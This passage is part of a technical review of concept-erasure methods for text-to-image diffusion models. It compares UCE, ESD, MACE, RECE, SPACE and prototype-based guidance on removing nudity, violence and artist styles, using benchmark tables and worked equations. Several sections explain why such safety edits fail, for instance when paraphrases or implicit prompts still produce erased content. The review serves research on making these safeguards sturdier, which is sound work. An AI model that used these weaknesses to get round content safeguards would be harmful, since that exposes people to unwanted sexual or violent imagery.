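| Celebrities | 30 | "a person" |
| Places | 20 | "a place" |
| Animals | 40 | "an animal" |

The most detailed results concern artists in PixArt-α. The researchers used CSD, a measure designed for comparing artistic styles, to count how many artists remained recognizable as they withheld the artist's name from more of the model's 28 blocks. The count was 156 with no intervention and 109 when they withheld the name from two blocks. With four blocks it fell to 32, a drop of about 80 percent from the original count. Eight artists remained recognizable with six blocks, and none with twelve.

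The number of blocks needed varied widely by artist. Patrick Caulfield, who painted flat areas of color with black outlines, needed two to four. Picasso needed six to eight, and Van Gogh about twelve. The styles faded gradually. Van Gogh's average style score fell from 0.853 to 0.832 with four blocks, 0.798 with eight and 0.753 with fourteen, so the exact number of blocks depends on the cutoff score chosen. The ranking of the artists is more secure, because Caulfield's score had already dropped from 0.901 to 0.779 with four blocks.

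Van Gogh is the usual test case for style erasure, and his style is among the most widely distributed in PixArt-α. Zarei and colleagues did not examine Stable Diffusion 1.4, but if the same is true there, papers that compare nudity with Van Gogh have used an unusually difficult style. That could be one reason Xiang and colleagues found more Van Gogh than nudity after some edits.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that simple, abstract styles need fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. This is plausible, but the evidence is slight. They grouped the artists by how many blocks each needed, gave the lists to the language model GPT-4o and asked it whether the groups matched known features of the artists' work. They acknowledge that a proper test would need independent descriptions of each style.

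They also compared their ranking with an exhaustive search over every run of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α. The best run lowered the style score by 0.081, and the six top-ranked blocks lowered it by 0.070. The ranking is about 28 times faster than the search and achieves most of the same reduction. But the top-ranked blocks didn't have to be adjacent, and they still lowered the score less than the best adjacent run, so a word's attention contribution is only an approximate guide to where the word matters.

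In the other categories, concentration depends on both the concept and the model. In FLUX, withholding the name had a much larger effect on copyrighted characters, places and celebrities than on animals. Withholding it from two of the 57 blocks was enough to markedly reduce CLIP similarity for the characters, which did not happen in PixArt-α or SANA. "A giraffe" covers many individuals in many poses, while "the Batman" always means much the same figure. *Six-CD* shows a similar gap between objects and characters.

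Zarei and colleagues also used the ranking for erasure. They took the 30 artists that PixArt-α imitates best and fine-tuned the model until a prompt with the artist's name produced what the prompt "a painting" would produce. Updating only five of the 28 blocks removed the styles about as well as updating all of them. It also did less damage to other artists' styles and to general image quality, used about 30 percent less memory and was 15 to 20 percent faster.

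Van Gogh appears among their examples of successful removal, although his name had to be withheld from about twelve blocks to remove his style. These results are compatible because a neutral prompt only stops a block from adding the style, whereas fine-tuning can change the block so that it counteracts what other blocks add. Editing a few blocks can therefore remove a concept that enters through many. If nudity also enters through many blocks, that alone would not explain why small edits fail to remove it.

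### Nudity and violence under the same test

The safety category in LOCK includes nudity, bloodied bodies and beatings. Zarei and colleagues plot results for it beside the other categories for all three models, intervening on anywhere from none to about half of the blocks. They report that their method performs well on NSFW material, among other content, and include pictures of it from FLUX. Their discussion of the plots contrasts characters, places and celebrities with animals, but they don't say where safety falls between them. They also give a number of blocks for artists but not for safety. Their written results therefore don't support the claim that nudity or violence is more widely distributed than a celebrity.

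The category would be hard to interpret in any case because it combines nudity and violence in one curve, although erasure methods often handle the two differently. The example prompts also all state the unwanted content outright, so the test shows where a word such as "naked" acts, which may be in only a few blocks. The erasure experiments did not cover nudity or violence. They covered artists, and the setup also listed copyrighted characters.

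Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report figures for both named styles and people in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, which studies a different family of generators. They examined Infinity-8B and HunyuanImage-3.0, which they class as coarse-to-fine models. Choosing layers alone worked poorly, they found, because a concept first emerges at certain coarse scales and only at scattered grid positions. They therefore ranked every combination of layer, scale and grid position by attention contribution and selected the top 5 percent.

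They then tried two kinds of erasure on the I2P prompts. One gave the selected positions neutral text during generation, with no training. The other fine-tuned the model using only those positions. The table gives the number of detections, with the FID on ordinary captions in brackets. FID measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from real photographs, and lower is better.

| Model and method | Nudity | Violence |
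|---|---|---|
| Infinity-8B, unedited | 211 (29.3) | 1,282 (29.3) |
| Neutral text | 55 (52.4) | 251 (46.2) |
| Fine-tuning | 75 (29.9) | 306 (30.1) |
| HunyuanImage-3.0, unedited | 652 (26.4) | 1,066 (26.4) |
| Neutral text | 80 (48.3) | 245 (44.6) |
| Fine-tuning | 112 (26.9) | 298 (27.1) |

Using neutral text at 5 percent of the positions removed 74 percent of the nudity detections in Infinity-8B and 88 percent in HunyuanImage-3.0. It removed 80 and 77 percent of the violence detections, respectively. These reductions are large for a benchmark in which many prompts never name the content, and they are evidence that broad concepts are not too diffuse for targeted intervention to work.

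However, the quality of ordinary pictures dropped badly. The neutral text probably displaces the prompt's content at those positions, whether or not that content relates to nudity. Fine-tuning avoided nearly all of this damage but left somewhat more of the unwanted content.

The 5 percent also measures something different from four blocks out of 28. A transformer layer applies the same weights at every position of the grid, so selecting positions determines where the weights receive neutral text, not which weights are used. Jiang and colleagues report no celebrities or artists in this comparison, so it can't show whether named concepts would have been easier.

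### What a search for a name can find

All of these methods start from the words that name the concept, so they locate where a mention of Van Gogh affects the image. The ability to paint swirling skies may lie partly or mostly elsewhere in the model, and a prompt intervention leaves that ability fully intact because it changes no weights.

One causal tracing experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4 separates the caption's mention of an object from the model's ability to draw it. Basu and colleagues restored a single early ResNet block from the clean run and replaced the entire caption with noise in every cross-attention layer after it. The right object still appeared. The later layers had no usable text, so they must have completed the object from the partly formed image. The car experiment by Gandikota and colleagues suggests the same.

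The methods also need a pair of prompts, one with the concept and one without. This is easy for an artist, because deleting the name leaves an ordinary request for a painting. An implicit prompt for nudity or violence doesn't name the concept, so it has no word to delete or token to trace. Researchers can only find the relevant layers with explicit prompts and hope that the same layers matter for implicit ones.

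A model can generate even a named concept when the prompt doesn't name it. When Basu and colleagues edited the text encoder so that "Eiffel Tower" produced the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. Their edit to remove Van Gogh's style worked on most paraphrases, including a description of him as a Dutch artist with one ear, but failed on "Starry night painting", which shares no token with his name. The edit had changed how the encoder handled the name, but the U-Net could still generate his style.

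## Why does an edit aimed at a word miss prompts that never use it?

"Starry night painting" still produced Van Gogh's style because the phrase shares no token with his name. Edits to cross-attention, where the text enters the U-Net, have a similar gap. The gap is easiest to see in Unified Concept Editing (UCE), because its new weights come from one equation short enough to work through by hand.

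### One equation and three words

Gandikota and colleagues choose the matrix $W$ that minimizes UCE's two sums of squared errors, one over the concepts to erase ($E$, with target outputs $v_i^*$) and one over the concepts to preserve ($P$). At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} (Wc_i - v_i^*)\,c_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} (Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j)\,c_j^\top = 0$$

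Collecting the terms that contain $W$ on one side and multiplying by an inverse matrix gives the new weights:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{c_i \in E} v_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i \in E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} c_j c_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

Take a toy model whose text vectors have only three entries. Let $e_1 = (1,0,0)$ stand for "unicorn", $e_2 = (0,1,0)$ for "horse" and $e_3 = (0,0,1)$ for "horn". Let $W^{\text{old}}$ be the identity matrix, so that every word's output equals its input. The task is to erase "unicorn", with "horse" as the substitute, and to keep "horse" and "horn". The matrix to invert is then also the identity, which leaves

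$$W = e_2e_1^\top + e_2e_2^\top + e_3e_3^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column is the new output for "unicorn", which now matches the output for "horse". The second and third columns are the outputs for "horse" and "horn", which haven't changed.

Now someone asks for a horse with a horn. The prompt contains $e_2$ and $e_3$, whose keys and values have not changed, so cross-attention gives the later layers the same information as before. Starting from the same noise, the toy model produces the same picture as before the edit, including the unicorn if there was one.

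Giving the erasure more weight in the equation would make no difference here, because both sums of errors are already zero. Since $W$ acts linearly, preserving its outputs for "horse" and "horn" guarantees that its output for every weighted sum of the two also stays the same.

A word can escape the edit even if nobody lists it as something to preserve. The text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 entries, and a typical edit involves far fewer concepts than that, so the matrix in the second bracket has no inverse. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, write UCE's objective with an extra penalty, $\lambda \lVert W - W^{\text{old}} \rVert^2$, which solves this problem by discouraging any change to the weights. Suppose the edit erases a single vector $c$ of length one, replaces it with $c^*$ and lists nothing to preserve. For any text vector $u$, the solution then works out to

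$$Wu = W^{\text{old}}u + \frac{c \cdot u}{1+\lambda}\; W^{\text{old}}(c^* - c)$$

The edit changes the output in proportion to $c \cdot u$, the overlap between $u$ and the erased vector $c$. The output for a synonym with an overlap of 0.8 changes four fifths as much as the output for the name itself. With an overlap of 0.1 it changes a tenth as much, and for a word whose vector is at right angles to the name's, it doesn't change at all.

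An edit aimed at one word also affects other wordings if the text encoder gives them vectors close to that word's. An artist's name has few alternatives, but a prompt can lead to nudity or violence without containing any word whose vector is close to "nudity" or "violence".

Applying the edit to fewer layers doesn't stop other wordings from invoking the concept. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses UCE as a baseline, along with LocoEdit, which makes the same kind of closed-form edit only in selected layers. The selection only determines where the name loses its effect. *ACE* (2025) similarly points out that methods that block a token's information in cross-attention fail if different words invoke the concept, or if its features appear without the token.

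### How a name leaks into the words around it

For simplicity, the toy model gives every word a fixed vector. A real text encoder mixes information between words, so in "a horse with a horn" the vector for "horn" also carries information about the horse. That vector may therefore be closer to "unicorn" than the vector for "horn" alone is, in which case the edit would change part of it.

But mixing also creates a problem, because it spreads a name's meaning to the rest of the prompt. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, took a prompt containing "puppy" and replaced that word's vector with the vector of the marker that ends the text. Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy. The end marker comes after every word, so its vector had absorbed enough information about the puppy to produce one. UCE fits its new weights to the last token of a name, so traces of the name in other tokens change only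 as far as they overlap with that token.

MACE first deals with the traces a name leaves in the words around it. It solves nearly the same equation as UCE, but applies it to the vectors of those surrounding words. To erase "airplane", for example, it adjusts the weights so that the surrounding words give the outputs they would have given if the prompt had said "sky". This step doesn't change the name's own output.

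A second step targets the name. The method generates eight pictures of the concept, marks the region where it appears in each, and trains a small addition to the key and value matrices that reduces attention from that region to the name. When Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the first step alone, which they had kept mild to protect other celebrities, reduced the share of recognizable pictures from 96 percent to 68 percent. The full method reduced it to 4 percent.

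Leakage explains why an edit can fail even when the prompt contains the name. It can't explain failures on prompts that never contained it.

### Changing the layers that take in text, or all the others

ESD, the fine-tuning method from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, doesn't have to work through the text at all. Gandikota and colleagues start from the images that the edited model should produce. An image $x$ should become less likely the better it fits the unwanted concept $c$:

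$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the new ones, and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. A diffusion model can't compute $P(c \mid x)$ directly, but Bayes' rule turns it into $P(x \mid c)\,P(c)/P(x)$. Taking the gradient of the logarithm removes $P(c)$, which doesn't depend on the image. The remaining gradients correspond to noise predictions, which the model does make, and the result is a target for training:

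$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

The term in brackets also appears in classifier-free guidance. It is the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. Guidance adds a multiple of this difference to the unprompted prediction, while ESD subtracts a multiple of it.

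In each training step, the model being edited partly denoises a picture for the prompt $c$. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in that picture with and without the prompt, and the formula combines the two predictions into a target. Training moves the edited model's prediction toward that target. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the loss as the squared distance between the two. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 of these steps and needed the concept's name but no pictures from outside the model.

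The two main variants of ESD use the same formula and differ only in which weights they train. ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net.

Both variants are trained only on the prompt $c$, but they affect other prompts differently. ESD-x changes how the text influences the picture, so it mainly affects prompts that contain the name or something close to it. The layers that ESD-u changes receive no text, so they can match the target only by processing the partly formed image differently. That change also applies whenever another prompt leads to a similar image.

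Gandikota and colleagues showed the difference using Van Gogh's style. ESD-x removed it when the prompt named him and barely changed other artists' work, whereas ESD-u also removed features of his style from pictures in the manner of other painters. They therefore recommend ESD-x for styles, to avoid affecting other artists' work, and ESD-u for nudity, which should disappear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

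Researchers still use the division, including on models it wasn't designed for. Yang and colleagues adapted both variants to image generators that work from coarse to fine scales, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses ESD-x as a baseline.

Gandikota and colleagues tested style removal by showing 13 people five real works by an artist and asking them to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another image was by the same artist. The study covered four contemporary artists and one manga series.

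| Image shown | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real work by the artist | 3.85 |
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.21 |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| After a negative prompt | 2.22 |
| After SLD | 2.00 |
| After ESD-x | 1.12 |

A rating of 1.12 is close to the lowest possible score and far below the rating for similar artists, so ESD-x didn't just move the pictures to a neighboring style. But every prompt included the artist's name, in the form "art by [artist]". The study shows that the name stopped producing the style, which is what ESD-x should achieve, but it didn't test whether the model could still paint in that style when asked in other words.

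Lu and colleagues did test synonyms, though for objects instead of styles. They erased each of ten everyday classes, such as cats and airplanes, from its own copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then prompted each copy with the erased name and with three synonyms. The table shows how often CLIP still recognized the object, as a percentage averaged over the ten classes.

| Method | Layers it changes | Erased name | Synonyms |
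|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | none | 98.6 | 83.6 |
| ESD-x | cross-attention | 26.9 | 31.6 |
| UCE | cross-attention | 13.5 | 23.2 |
| ESD-u | the rest of the U-Net | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| MACE | cross-attention | 8.5 | 10.5 |

The synonyms worked less well than the names even before the edits, so each column should be compared with its own starting rate. UCE left 14 percent of that rate for the names and 28 percent for the synonyms, while ESD-x left 27 and 38 percent. ESD-u left 19 percent for both, as expected, since it edits layers that receive no text. UCE's gap was especially wide for cars, where it left 5 percent of images for "automobile" but 37 percent for its synonyms.

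ESD-u's wider reach also impaired generation of the nine objects it should have preserved. CLIP recognized them in 87 percent of images, down from 99 percent, while the three cross-attention methods all stayed above 97 percent.

Even so, ESD-x does generalize beyond the words it trains on. Gandikota and colleagues applied it to five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "a famous landmark of Paris", and then asked for the tower by name. The unedited model drew it in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models in 38 on average. They conclude that the method responds to meaning and not just to specific words. This is partly true, and the equation for UCE suggests why, since descriptions of the tower have vectors that overlap with its name. But the edited models still drew the tower nearly half as often as the unedited model did, and the Eiffel Tower is a single object with a fixed appearance.

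### How little the wording reveals

The need for a method like ESD-u depends on how often prompts lead to unwanted pictures without naming what they show. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) introduced I2P, the usual set of test prompts, in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. They searched Lexica, a collection of pictures that people had made with Stable Diffusion, for 26 terms for inappropriate content, including "nudity" and "violence". Lexica ranks pictures by how well they match the search term, whatever their prompts say. For each term, the researchers collected the prompts behind the top 250 pictures, then removed duplicates.

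Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images from these prompts 39 percent of the time, according to Q16 and NudeNet combined. The rate was 35 percent for the sexual category and 43 percent for violence. But the researchers also scored the prompts with Perspective API, which rates how toxic text is, and only 1.5 percent counted as toxic. A prompt's toxicity was only weakly correlated with how often it produced inappropriate images, and the researchers found no apparent link between such images and the most frequent words. They conclude that suppressing "bad" words is not a reliable safeguard.

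Some of the 98.5 percent of prompts that aren't toxic may still name the content, since a prompt can mention a nude statue or a battlefield without being toxic. The correlation is also weaker because the researchers kept only prompts whose pictures already looked inappropriate, which leaves out the many harmless prompts with harmless results. Among everything people type into an image generator, the words would probably predict the picture better than they do within I2P.

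Associations in the training data explain why some prompts produce nudity without mentioning it. Schramowski and colleagues combined one neutral word with the names of 50 countries and generated 100 images for each. On average, 35 percent of the images contained nudity, but for Japan the rate was over 75 percent. In the training data, 90 percent of the 100 images that best matched the phrase for Japan were explicit, compared with an average of 22 percent across the 50 countries. The model had learned to associate a nationality with nudity because the two appeared together so often in its training data. An edit to the vector for "nudity" need not break that association.

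Schramowski and colleagues' method, SLD, avoids the problem by acting on the picture during generation. At each denoising step, it calculates how a list of 20 unwanted concepts would change the partly formed image, and steers away from that change where the image is already moving toward it. The prompt doesn't have to contain any words from the list. At the strongest setting, the share of inappropriate images fell from 39 to 9 percent overall, and from 43 to 14 percent for violence. The researchers believe that most of the remaining cases were images that Q16 had wrongly flagged.

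However, I2P is a favorable test for this list. Fourteen of the list's 20 terms were also search terms for collecting the benchmark, so the prompts came from pictures that CLIP already matched to those words. I2P is less likely to include prompts for violent pictures that CLIP doesn't associate with any of the terms.

ESD-u also did well on I2P, where targeting "nudity" reduced the number of images with exposed body parts by 83 percent, from 796 to 134. Gandikota and colleagues also compared the two variants at a higher strength, using Q16 and NudeNet together. Consistent with their argument, the share of inappropriate images in the sexual category fell from 35 percent to 23 percent with ESD-x and to 12 percent with ESD-u.

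The choice of target words still mattered for violence. ESD-u at normal strength, with only "nudity" as its target, reduced the share of inappropriate images in the violence category from 43 to 37 percent. With SLD's list of 20 terms as the target, it reduced the share to 24 percent. So even an edit outside cross-attention depends on training with the right target terms.

Lu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on I2P that complicates the case for ESD-u. NudeNet's total includes armpits, bellies and feet, which made up about half of the detections in the unedited model, so the last column excludes them.

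| Method | All detections | Breasts, buttocks and genitals |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 743 | 362 |
| ESD-x | 315 | 144 |
| UCE | 182 | 62 |
| ESD-u | 123 | 42 |
| MACE | 111 | 36 |

ESD-u again did much better than ESD-x. But MACE, which changes only cross-attention, left slightly fewer detections than ESD-u in both columns. MACE's edit also covered more of the text than ESD-x's, including four terms for nudity, extra prompts written by a language model, and the words around each term. Editing only where the text enters the model can evidently remove most of the nudity on I2P if the edit covers enough wordings, so the choice of layers can't be the whole explanation. MACE did far worse on I2P in Moon and colleagues' benchmark, where it was used to remove three kinds of unsafe content at once.

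UCE's results vary just as much between studies. In Gandikota and colleagues' own test on I2P, UCE reduced nudity by 49 percent, about as much as ESD-x, while ESD-u reduced it by 64 percent. Lu and colleagues' counts imply a 76 percent reduction for UCE. Different target terms may explain some of this gap. In both studies, ESD-u removed more nudity than UCE.

### Better targets than a single word

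In *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to make up for the narrow coverage of a single word by giving ESD a growing list of words for nudity. The results soon stopped improving, and the quality of ordinary pictures got worse.

Their method, Co-Erasing, describes the unwanted concept with images as well as a word. The original model first generates 200 images of the concept. During training, an image encoder turns one of these into vectors that enter the U-Net through a second set of cross-attention layers, alongside the vectors for the word. The training target is the same as ESD's, except that $c$ now stands for the word and the image together. After training, the edited model doesn't need the image branch and takes ordinary text prompts.

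Pictures show more than the concept being erased. A picture of a church may include trees, and training against the whole picture would also damage the model's ability to draw trees. Li and colleagues therefore use the word to filter the image vectors, which in this example keeps the cross and the Gothic windows and suppresses the trees. The table shows what each part of the method contributed when they erased nudity. The middle column gives the percentage of hand-written test prompts that still produced nudity.

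| Description of nudity during training | Prompts still producing nudity | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 20.4 | 17.3 |
| Word and unfiltered images | 4.3 | 23.0 |
| Word and filtered images | 0.85 | 18.8 |
| Word and real photographs | 14.4 | 23.9 |

With filtered images, almost no prompts still produced nudity, and ordinary pictures became only slightly worse. Real photographs worked much less well than the model's own pictures. Li and colleagues suggest this is because real photographs don't match what the model has learned about the concept. The images also cut SLD's nude results on I2P from 125 to 22.

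The Co-Erasing paper also offers CLIP similarity scores as evidence, but they are weaker support than they look. Pictures in which nudity survived an edit scored as much more similar to the model's own nude images than to the word "nudity". But CLIP tends to rate two images as more similar than an image and a text, even when the text describes the image perfectly, so the comparison is biased toward images. The results in the table support the method better, though Co-Erasing gives up locality by fine-tuning the entire U-Net.

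RECE extends the closed-form approach without using images. It repeats UCE's edit on other text vectors that still produce the concept, whether or not they match a real word. In Novello and Tonello's tests on the 142 nudity prompts in I2P, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced nudity in 67 percent of images before any edit, 39 percent after UCE and 18 percent after RECE.

Novello and Tonello take a different route with SPACE. They noticed that closed-form edits become less effective on larger models. The key and value matrices contain 19 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in SD-XL, and they argue that UCE spreads many tiny changes across all of them. SPACE adds a second penalty to UCE's objective, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights:

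$$\min_W \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{UCE}}(W) + \lambda_s \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|$$

This penalty pushes small weights to exactly zero, so the edit relies on larger changes to the few that remain. The equation no longer has a one-step solution, but an iterative method solves it in under two minutes. In SD-XL, 80 to 90 percent of the cross-attention weights become zero.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPACE reduced the share of nude images to 21 percent, or to 3 percent with a stronger penalty. On SD-XL, the number of images with nudity fell from 61 to 37 with UCE and to 16 with SPACE. When Novello and Tonello increased UCE's erasure weight to remove Van Gogh's style from SD-XL, the images stopped matching their prompts before the style was gone.

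SPACE is stronger partly because it is less selective. After it erased Van Gogh from SD-XL, a CLIP-based test detected Picasso's style in only 58 percent of images, down from 100 percent. The same test detected Van Gogh's style in 72 percent of images after SPACE and 86 percent after UCE. The measures for styles and nudity differ, but on this newer model Van Gogh's style seems to have survived both edits at least as well as nudity did.

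Novello and Tonello also found that the best target and substitute for nudity depended on both the model and the method. For artists, they gave every method the same target and substitute. The word "nudity" worked as the target for both UCE and SPACE on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On SD-XL, SPACE did better when the target described an unclothed woman and the substitute described a clothed woman. On Juggernaut-XL, a fine-tuned version of SD-XL, a different target worked well with the same substitute. These alternatives made UCE worse, so the researchers kept "nudity" as its target throughout. The two methods therefore had different targets on the larger models, and some of SPACE's advantage there may come from its wording.

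The phrase for SD-XL also describes only women. Detections of bare male chests fell too, from eight to two, but eight is too few to show whether an edit aimed at one kind of nude picture reliably removes another.

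## How many different pictures count as nudity or violence?

An edit aimed at the word "nudity" mostly removes nude women. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, which introduced RECE, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated 60 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from that word alone. NudeNet detected 89 female body parts in them and one male body part. On I2P, UCE left 18 percent of female chests and genitals and 48 percent of male ones, while RECE left 4 percent and 18 percent. Five of the six methods they compared showed this bias toward removing female nudity.

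Adding more synonyms wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the pictures that survive erasure look different from the ones the target word produces. Pictures of violence vary even more than pictures of nudity.

### A state of the body and an event

Nudity is a state of a body, and a person can be more or less dressed while the rest of the picture stays the same. Violence is an event, usually with an attacker, a victim, a means and an injury. A picture can show any of these without the others, such as a bruised face or a man aiming a rifle. Gore and violence can also appear separately, as in a picture of surgery or of a bloodless robbery at gunpoint.

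The difference affects how researchers prepare training images. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) uses one pair of opposites for nudity, undressed and dressed. For violence it uses four themes (blood, suffering, guns and horror), each with its own harmless counterpart. The counterpart of a man with a gun is a man "with peace", a phrase that barely describes an image. Training on violence was also less stable, so the researchers trained a separate add-on for each theme, then combined the four.

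*GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the erasure of violence with two men fighting, a plane dropping bombs, a woman with blood on her head and a war between wolf packs. These scenes have almost nothing visual in common. Its four prompts for nudity use four synonyms of one adjective.

### Who decides what counts?

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) lists nine sample I2P prompts, including one for a blood transfusion gone wrong and one for an enraged woman painted partly in the style of Jenny Saville and partly in that of Rembrandt. The transfusion is disturbing, but nobody attacks anyone. Saville is known for large nudes, so a picture that follows the second prompt might show the woman nude, and many people would still see no reason to block it.

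Classifiers don't settle borderline cases such as artistic nudes. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) treats every artistic nude as safe and counts how many artworks each of three classifiers flags. The classifier that flagged the fewest artworks also flagged only 72 percent of the images in the pornographic comparison set, so it was more lenient toward all nudity and no better at telling art from pornography.

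Even when nudity is defined by a list of body parts, researchers must choose which parts to count. In Gong and colleagues' test, NudeNet made 646 detections in the unedited model's I2P images and 66 after RECE. Leaving out feet, bellies and armpits reduces these counts to 304 and 18. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also leaves out male chests, which would make the counts about 258 and 12. RECE therefore left 10, 6 or 5 percent of the detections, depending on the definition.

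For violence, the choice of target has larger consequences. Erasing "blood" may also remove pictures of surgery and blood donation, and erasing "gun" may affect pictures of hunters and portraits of soldiers. If the developer targets neither, bloodshed and gunfights may both survive. Before choosing a method, the developer has to decide whether it is more acceptable to lose harmless pictures or to leave violent ones.

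### One direction or sixteen

Cai and colleagues argue that methods fail on broad concepts because they represent each concept with a single direction in the model's vector space. As a toy example, suppose bloodshed, gunfights and riots lie at right angles to one another, with a bloody picture at $(1,0,0)$, a gunfight at $(0,1,0)$ and a riot at $(0,0,1)$. Their average points along $(1,1,1)$. To cancel the blood completely, the sampler has to subtract all of $(1,1,1)$, which leaves $(0,-1,-1)$ and so pushes the picture away from gunfights and riots that it never contained. A weaker subtraction does less damage but leaves some of the blood.

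If each kind of violence had its own direction, the sampler could subtract only $(1,0,0)$. Averaging would lose little for a character such as Pikachu, whose pictures all resemble one another.

Cai and colleagues find these separate directions, which they call concept prototypes, from the model's own pictures:

1. They write prompts that contain the concept, 400 for each unsafe concept, and pair each with a version that leaves the concept out and keeps everything else.
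2. The model generates four images from each version, using the same random seeds for both. CLIP turns every image into a vector, and the researchers subtract each "without" vector from each "with" vector, which gives 16 differences per pair.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the differences into $K$ clusters. The average of each cluster is a prototype.
4. The image generator takes text, so the researchers train a short string of artificial token vectors for each prototype until CLIP's text encoder gives an output that points in nearly the same direction.

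When someone enters a prompt, the program looks for the most similar prototype. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the sampler subtracts that prototype's influence at every denoising step:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z_t,c) = \epsilon(z_t) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t)\big] - \beta\,\big[\epsilon(z_t,p^{*})-\epsilon(z_t)\big]$$

The first two terms are standard classifier-free guidance, where $\epsilon(z_t)$ is the prediction for an empty prompt. In the third term, $p^*$ is the text version of the chosen prototype and $\beta$ sets the strength of the subtraction. The method changes no weights, so it is an intervention at sampling time rather than a localized edit.

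The sampler uses only one prototype per prompt, although a prompt for a bloody riot needs two. It also selects that prototype based on the prompt's text, so an implicit prompt that resembles none of the prototypes gets no protection.

To see what the prototypes represent, Cai and colleagues looked for the closest words in CLIP's vocabulary. Their table for violence lists 12 prototypes in four groups: unrest and sieges; crime and policing; contact sports and physical combat; and bars, nightlife and city streets. Only one of the 12 is mainly about blood and injury. The closest words to another are "stadiums", "cheerleader" and "kickoff". The listed words include no weapons, although gunfights are one of the paper's three examples of violence.

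The 16 prototypes for "sexual" content fall into five groups: nude women, lingerie and swimwear, men, artistic nudes, and a mixed remainder that includes one prototype the authors call noise. By number of groups, sexual content is as varied as violence. But most of its prototypes concern a human body and how much of it is covered, whereas the ones for violence range from a crowd to a bartender.

The sports and bar prototypes show the boundary problem again. They may reflect what tends to accompany violence in the model's pictures, and some viewers would call a rugby tackle or a Muay Thai bout violent. A harmless request for a football match could resemble the sports prototype closely enough to trigger the guidance, which would push the picture away from football. Gore appears under both "violence" and "shocking".

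### Results on I2P

The table shows the percentage of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images that Q16 flagged when each method targeted all seven I2P categories at once. TRCE is an editing method from 2025. The ESD figures come from Gong and colleagues because Cai and colleagues' table swaps the rates for violence and illegal activity. Cai and colleagues' table also lists the unedited model's overall rate, 35.6 percent, as the rate for SLD, which Gong and colleagues reported as 20.8 percent.

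| Category | Unedited | ESD | RECE | TRCE | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 54.5 | 16.4 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Shocking | 42.1 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 10.1 |
| Violence | 40.1 | 16.7 | 14.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Self-harm | 35.5 | 11.1 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Hate | 21.2 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Harassment | 19.7 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Illegal activity | 19.4 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
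| Overall | 35.6 | 12.2 | 8.5 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

All four methods left a larger share of the violence than of the sexual content. ESD left 42 percent of the violence and 30 percent of the sexual content, RECE left 35 and 16, TRCE left 15 and 3, and the prototypes left 14 and 3. One would expect this if violence takes more forms, but researchers did not consistently find the difference when they erased nudity and violence separately.

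The prototypes cut the remaining violence by more than half compared with RECE, but did slightly worse on shocking content. The prototypes for shocking content range from butchery and zombies to dangerous stunts and beachwear, so this category should have improved a lot if covering more forms were the main remedy.

Cai and colleagues show examples in which TRCE removes bloodshed but leaves gunfights and riots. Yet in their table, TRCE's rate for violence is only 0.4 points higher than their own method's. This may be because I2P contains few gunfights and riots, because Q16 misses them, or because the examples are unusual.

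### Do the prototype counts measure variety?

Cai and colleagues used 16 prototypes for each unsafe concept, two for a character and one for an artist's style. These numbers are settings and don't measure how varied each concept is. The k-means algorithm returns as many clusters as the researchers request, whether or not the data contain that many natural groups.

The paper tests two broad concepts, "sexual" and "shocking", with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 prototypes. As the number increased from 1 to 16, the detectors found less unwanted content, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. With more than 16, the match largely recovered and the suppression stayed competitive. The paper calls 16 the best compromise, though by this description 32 or more might be at least as good.

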